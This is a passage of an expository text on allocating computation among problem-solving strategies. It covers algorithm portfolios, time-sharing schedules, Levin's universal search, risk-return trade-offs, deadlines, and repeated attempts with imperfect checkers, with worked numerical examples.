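In a separate analysis, Callaway and colleagues calculated the exact value of a simulation in this task and found the weights that matched it best. When the cost per simulation was low, the value of perfect information had a large weight. At a cost of 0.1, that weight fell to zero and the one-step estimate was almost exactly right, because a second simulation was rarely worthwhile.

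Learning each policy also took 500 rounds of adjustment with 2,500 practice decisions in each, or 1.25 million decisions altogether. That much practice makes sense only if the agent will face many similar decisions or can practise with little effort.

Lugoloobi and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in 2026 by using their probes' predictions to choose how long a model should reason. But they made this choice before the model started on a problem, not while it was reasoning.

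A third approach is to reason about deliberation at one level only, as the one-step policy does, and ignore the computation that this reasoning requires. This is sensible when the reasoning takes much less computation than the process it controls. A few arithmetic operations are worth doing to avoid an unnecessary hour-long simulation, but they might not be if the simulation itself takes only a few operations.

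None of these replies proves that an agent has deliberated for the best possible time once every level of deliberation is counted. They end the regress by having the agent follow some rule without first asking whether it is the best one. The resulting loss may be small, though. In the first example, the one-step policy earns 0.583 before costs, and no policy can earn more than 0.625. A better policy could therefore gain at most 0.042 plus the cost of the simulation. If finding one would cost more than that, the agent should use the one-step policy, however many levels of deliberation it could add.

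That limit depends on the agent's initial probabilities. An overconfident agent may stop thinking too soon under any of these rules, just as it may skip a useful test. It can discover the mistake only from the results of its decisions.

An agent that makes many similar decisions can compare rules by their actual results, as long as it counts the time each rule takes. Callaway and colleagues did this in a simulated emergency where a manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives, with time for only some of the available forecasts. They report that their learned policy was still worth using after counting the time it spent choosing forecasts.

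## Dividing effort among several strategies

An agent that can't predict which strategy will work can run several in turn, giving each a slice of time, and stop as soon as one succeeds. Computer scientists call a set of strategies used this way a *portfolio*. Xu and colleagues explain that the term now also covers sets from which the agent picks a single strategy, and mixtures of the two approaches, such as SATzilla, which makes two short runs before it picks a strategy.

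### Taking turns

Suppose five solvers take turns on a puzzle, one minute at a time, and the fastest needs two minutes. It will finish within ten minutes in total. In general, if the best of *n* strategies needs time *t*, sharing time equally takes at most about *nt*. The agent doesn't need to estimate any strategy's chances, and the bound holds even if the other strategies would run forever.

No schedule fixed in advance has a better worst case than dividing time equally. Suppose only one of the *n* strategies works, and it needs *t* hours. Under any schedule, that strategy may be the last to receive *t* hours. By then every other strategy has received at least *t* hours too, so the agent has spent at least *nt* hours in total.

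An agent that knows more about its strategies can often do better than if it divided its effort equally. Suppose strategy A finishes in 10 hours with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes, while strategy B always takes 30 hours.

| Plan | Hours if A works | Hours if A never finishes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | never ends | unlimited |
| B alone | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Equal sharing | 20 | 60 | 40 |
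| A for 10 hours, then B | 10 | 40 | 25 |

The last plan is the best, but it depends on knowing the 10-hour figure. If the agent gives up on A after 5 hours, it always takes 35 hours. If it waits 20 hours before switching, it takes 30 hours on average, the same as B alone. Equal sharing doesn't require this knowledge and still avoids an endless run, but here it takes 10 hours longer on average than B alone.

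### Unequal shares

An agent can also use a prediction without relying on it completely. A strategy that needs *t* hours and gets a share *w* of the time finishes after *t*/*w* hours. Suppose exactly one of two strategies will work and it needs 10 hours, but the agent doesn't know that figure. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the first strategy will work.

| Share for the first strategy | Hours if the first works | Hours if the second works | Average if the 90% is right | Average if the true chance is 60% |
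|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 13.3 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 100 | 20 | 46.7 |
| 100% | 10 | never ends | unlimited | unlimited |

When both strategies would need the same time, the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, here 3 to 1. Matching the shares to the probabilities themselves, which gives the likelier strategy 90%, does no better on average than equal sharing. The last column shows how much an overconfident agent can lose by favouring one strategy too heavily.

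### Schedules learned from past runs

An agent with a record of past run times can use it to build a schedule. *Combining Multiple Heuristics Online* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) develops ways to do this using only the run times and no features of the puzzles. *New Techniques for Algorithm Portfolio Design* (Streeter and Smith, 2012) describes a simple version, in which the agent repeatedly adds the run that would solve the most additional puzzles from the record per hour.

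A 10-hour run of strategy A solves half the puzzles, or 5% per hour, and a 30-hour run of strategy B solves all of them, or about 3.3% per hour. The method therefore schedules A for 10 hours and then B, which is the best plan in the table. On the puzzles in the record, its average time is at most four times that of the best possible schedule. Guaranteeing any smaller factor is NP-hard.

Streeter and Smith also combine schedules with features. Suppose the agent can tell whether each puzzle is large or small, and whether it is random or structured. As puzzles arrive, their method learns to nearly match the four-times guarantee on both the large puzzles and the structured ones, even though these groups overlap and may need different schedules. Learning takes some extra time, but the bound on this extra time per puzzle halves when the number of puzzles grows sixteenfold.

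These schedules depend on whether the agent can pause a run and resume it later. In an example from Streeter and Smith, two strategies each need 3 hours, and the agent runs the first for 2 hours, the second for 2 and then the first for up to 4. The first strategy finishes after 5 hours in total if it can continue where it stopped, or after 7 if it has to start again. An agent that can't pause its strategies can run each for 1 hour, then each for 2, then each for 4 and so on. If there are *n* strategies and the best needs *t* hours, where *t* is at least 1, this takes less than 4*nt* hours.

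The agent can also change the shares while it works. Karahalios and van Hoeve (2021) tested this with variants of a method for graph colouring, the problem of colouring points so that no two connected points have the same colour. They compared predicting the best variant beforehand, dividing time equally among the variants, and adjusting each variant's time during the search. Adjusting the time worked best overall.

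### Universal search

In principle, an agent can share its time among all possible programs, but it can't give them equal shares because there are infinitely many. In *universal search*, a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973, a program that is *l* bits long gets 2^(−*l*) of the time, so each additional bit halves its share. The shares can't add up to more than 1 because no program's code may be the beginning of another's. For example, four programs with the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 would get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the time.

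Marcus Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reviews the method and its guarantee. (He is not the Hutter who studied run-time prediction.) If some program of *l* bits can solve the puzzle, universal search takes at most

2^*l* × (*the program's run time* + *the time to check its answer*).

The factor 2^*l* doesn't depend on the puzzle, so universal search is the program mentioned earlier that no other program can beat by more than a constant factor. The agent can use it without knowing which program is best.

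The constant is usually far too large for practical use. If a 20-bit program would find and check an answer in one second, universal search could take 12 days. For a 100-bit program, which is still very short, it could take up to about 4 × 10^22 years. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether this exponential dependence on program length could become polynomial.

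Universal search also needs a quick way to check answers, because most of the programs it runs are unrelated to the problem and may output anything. It can find values that solve a SAT problem, since these are quick to check. If the problem has no solution, the search runs forever because no output passes the check.

Hutter's own method relies on proofs about programs instead of checks on their answers. It spends 10% of its time searching for proofs that a program solves the problem within some time limit, 10% calculating those limits for the puzzle at hand, and 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far. Its total time is at most five times the proven limit of any such program, plus extra time for finding the proof and calculating the limit. The factor of five is small, but the time to find a proof roughly doubles with each additional bit of its length. Hutter calls his bounds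 on the extra time "tremendous".

### Trading expected time against risk

An agent may care about how much its solution time varies as well as the average. Investors combine assets to get a better balance of return and risk than any one asset offers. Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997) applied this idea to combining algorithms in *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*. In the patent *Method and system for efficiently allocating resources for solving computationally hard problems*, Huberman and Lukose measure risk by the standard deviation of the solution time.

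Suppose a solver that makes random choices takes either 1 hour or 100 hours, with equal probability. The agent runs two independent copies on one processor and stops when either finishes.

| Second copy's share of the time | Average hours | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 3% | 34.6 | 41.7 |
| 9% | 30.8 | 45.8 |
| 50% | 51.5 | 85.7 |

Giving the second copy a small share of the effort reduces both the average time and the risk. It barely slows the first copy, and it lets the agent finish sooner when the first copy is slow and the second is quick. Shares between about 3% and 9% form what economists call an *efficient frontier*, where the agent can reduce the average only by accepting more risk. Equal sharing is worse than running one copy, because both copies are slow a quarter of the time, and the agent then waits 200 hours. An agent that knew some runs take 1 hour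 would do much better by restarting every hour, which takes 2 hours on average.

Huberman and Lukose found a similar pattern with a real solver on a graph-colouring puzzle with 100 points. The efficient shares for one of the two copies were between 1.3% and 6%. They then used the 1.3% share on 20 other random graphs without first measuring run times on them. On average, speed improved by 22% and risk by 10%.

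### Strategies that fail together

A second strategy helps only on problems where the first one fails or is slow. Suppose two strategies each solve 60% of puzzles, and the agent has time to run both in full. Together they solve between 60% of the puzzles, if both succeed on the same ones, and 100%, if each solves every puzzle the other fails on.

| How the failures are related | Puzzles that at least one strategy solves |
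|---|---|
| Both fail on the same puzzles | 60% |
| Partly related (correlation of 0.5) | 72% |
| Independent | 84% |
| Never fail on the same puzzle | 100% |

If both strategies fail on the same puzzles, the second adds no successes and, when the two share time equally, can double the time each success takes. This can easily happen when two solvers use the same method or two plans depend on the same doubtful assumption. In Huberman and Lukose's calculations, both the expected time and the risk fell as the correlation between two strategies' solution times went from 0.42 to −0.42.

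However, running different strategies isn't always better than running several copies of one. In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, Gomes and Selman (2013) ran randomised solvers on the same kind of grid puzzle as in the restart experiments, starting from an empty 20-by-20 grid. The Brelaz-S solver was more likely than R-Brelaz-R to finish almost immediately, but R-Brelaz-R was more likely to finish within any limit above about five backtracks. They used 10,000 runs of each solver to calculate the best combinations for different numbers of processors.

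With two processors, both should run R-Brelaz-R. With five, the agent can reduce the average time at slightly more risk by running Brelaz-S on one or two. With twenty, all should run Brelaz-S, because at least one copy will probably finish quickly. For example, if each copy has a 20% chance of finishing in the first minute, the chance that at least one of twenty does is 99%.

Gomes and Selman also found that one solver often did better than the others at every time limit, which left no reason to mix them. This was true of R-Brelaz-R on grids with at least 20% of the squares already filled.

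### Dividing effort before a deadline

When time is short, sharing it equally among strategies can make all of them fail. If the agent has time *L* and shares it equally among *n* strategies, it succeeds only if one of them needs no more than about *L*/*n*. In *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, Shperberg, Coles and colleagues give the example of two unfinished plans that each need five more minutes of work and will both be useless in six. The agent should give all six minutes to one plan, because splitting the time equally would finish neither.

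In the general problem, several planning processes share one processor. Each has a deadline, which may be uncertain. For instance, a plan to reach the airport by bus is useless once the bus has left. The agent divides processor time among the processes to maximize the chance that at least one produces a usable plan in time. Finding the best division is NP-hard even if the agent knows all the deadlines.

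Shperberg and colleagues therefore tested a greedy rule. If *f* is a process's chance of producing a plan in time after *e* hours of work, the rule favours the process with the highest value of

−log(1 − *f*)/*e*.

The rule uses a logarithm because the chances of failure multiply. Suppose the agent has six hours. One process has a 60% chance of success and needs all six hours, while three others each have a 30% chance and need two hours. The long process scores 0.15 and each short one scores 0.18. Together, the three short ones succeed with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, so the rule correctly puts them first. But if there were only one short process, the rule would still put it first, leaving too little time for the long one.

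The table shows each method's average success rate in the tests. Some of the run times and deadlines came from real planning problems and others from standard probability distributions.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 77% |
| Work on the plan most likely to succeed until it finishes or fails | 52% |
| Random choice | 38% |
| Equal sharing | 36% |

The greedy rule's figure is for the best of several settings, so it may somewhat overstate how well the rule performs. Its advantage over equal sharing was greatest with many processes. When 100 processes had run times clustered around typical values, equal sharing almost never succeeded, while the greedy rule succeeded every time with known deadlines and 76% of the time with uncertain ones. On the smallest problems, where the researchers could compute the best possible policy, the greedy rule was within 7 percentage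 points of it.

### Repeated attempts with a checker

When a strategy makes random choices, as language models usually do, the agent can try it again on the same problem. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the agent can recognise a success. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.1, ten attempts succeed 65% of the time and 22 attempts succeed 90% of the time.

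This formula works for a single problem whose *p* the agent knows. Using the average *p* of a collection of problems usually makes repeated attempts look better than they are. All three collections below have an average *p* of 0.2.

| Attempts per problem | Every problem has *p* = 0.2 | Half have *p* = 0.39, half 0.01 | A quarter have *p* = 0.8, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
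| 10 | 89% | 54% | 25% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 82% | 25% |

In the last collection, one failure lowers the next attempt's chance of success from 20% to 5%, so the agent should probably try a different strategy or a different problem.

Real language models' chances of success do vary this much between problems. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts at one of the terminal tasks used by Suvarna et al. (2026). At the model's average success rate of 22%, 32 straight failures would happen about once in 2,800 times, so its chance on that task was almost certainly much lower. Switching to GLM-5.2, which usually solved the task, would have helped far more than trying again.

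An agent also has to decide how much computation to use on each problem. The success rates that Lugoloobi and colleagues reported imply that GPT-OSS-20B solved at least 78.6% of problems at both its lowest and its highest reasoning effort, so the extra reasoning did not change the result for most problems. This is why choosing the effort by predicted success saved so much. If the agent has a reliable checker, it can instead start every problem at the lowest effort and increase it only when the answer fails the check.

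An unreliable checker limits what repetition can achieve. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and also accepts wrong ones with probability *f*, and the agent stops at the first answer it accepts. However many attempts the agent makes, its chance of ending up with a correct answer can't exceed

*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* and *f* both equal to 0.1, the first answer the agent accepts has a 53% chance of being right. If *p* is 0.01 and *f* is still 0.1, the chance is only 9%, because the agent will usually accept a wrong answer before it finds a right one.

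The language model that reviewed software fixes for Kaddour and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.58, which means it would rank a randomly chosen correct fix above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 58% of the time. Suppose it could compare two fixes for the same fault equally well, and that each fix independently had a 50% chance of being right. An agent that made two attempts would end up with a working fix 75% of the time if a perfect checker chose between them, but only 54% of the time if this model did. A single attempt would work 50% of the time, so the second would hardly be worth making.

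### When to commit to one strategy

Switching between strategies can take more time than it saves. Suppose strategy A has a 50% chance of succeeding after 10 hours, and strategy B always succeeds after 30. Running A for 10 hours and then B if A fails takes 25 hours on average, plus the time to switch in the half of cases where A fails. If a switch takes more than 10 hours, for example because a team has to learn new tools, the agent should commit to B from the start. Sharing time equally between A and B in one-hour slices requires up to 59 switches before B finishes, which adds almost 15 hours if each takes 15 minutes. Longer slices need fewer switches, but a quick strategy may then have to wait longer for its turn. Streeter and Smith's guarantees don't account for switching time.

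Strategies may also compete for resources other than time. Two solvers that each need 12 gigabytes of memory can't both stay loaded on a computer with 16, so at every switch the agent has to save one to disk or lose its progress. Some resources are useless when divided. A company that can afford one factory gains nothing by building half of each of two designs, so it should choose the better design.

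If the agent can't check the outcome, it doesn't know when to stop switching between strategies. It should usually give all its time to the strategy most likely to be right, unless it can learn something by comparing answers. If three independent attempts at a yes-or-no question are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. The agent can also use agreement to decide when to withhold an answer, as in a test by Sultan and colleagues that asked language models ten times whether a program would finish. Agreement protects less against wrong answers if the attempts tend to make the same mistakes.

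Commitment is also better when a failed attempt can do permanent damage. Suppose each attempt at repairing a database has a 20% chance of success and a 10% chance of destroying the only copy of the records, and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that keeps trying succeeds with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, even with a perfect checker and unlimited time. A slower method that works 70% of the time is better, even if the agent can use it only once. If the agent can copy the records first, a failed attempt only wastes time, so the agent can keep trying the quick method.
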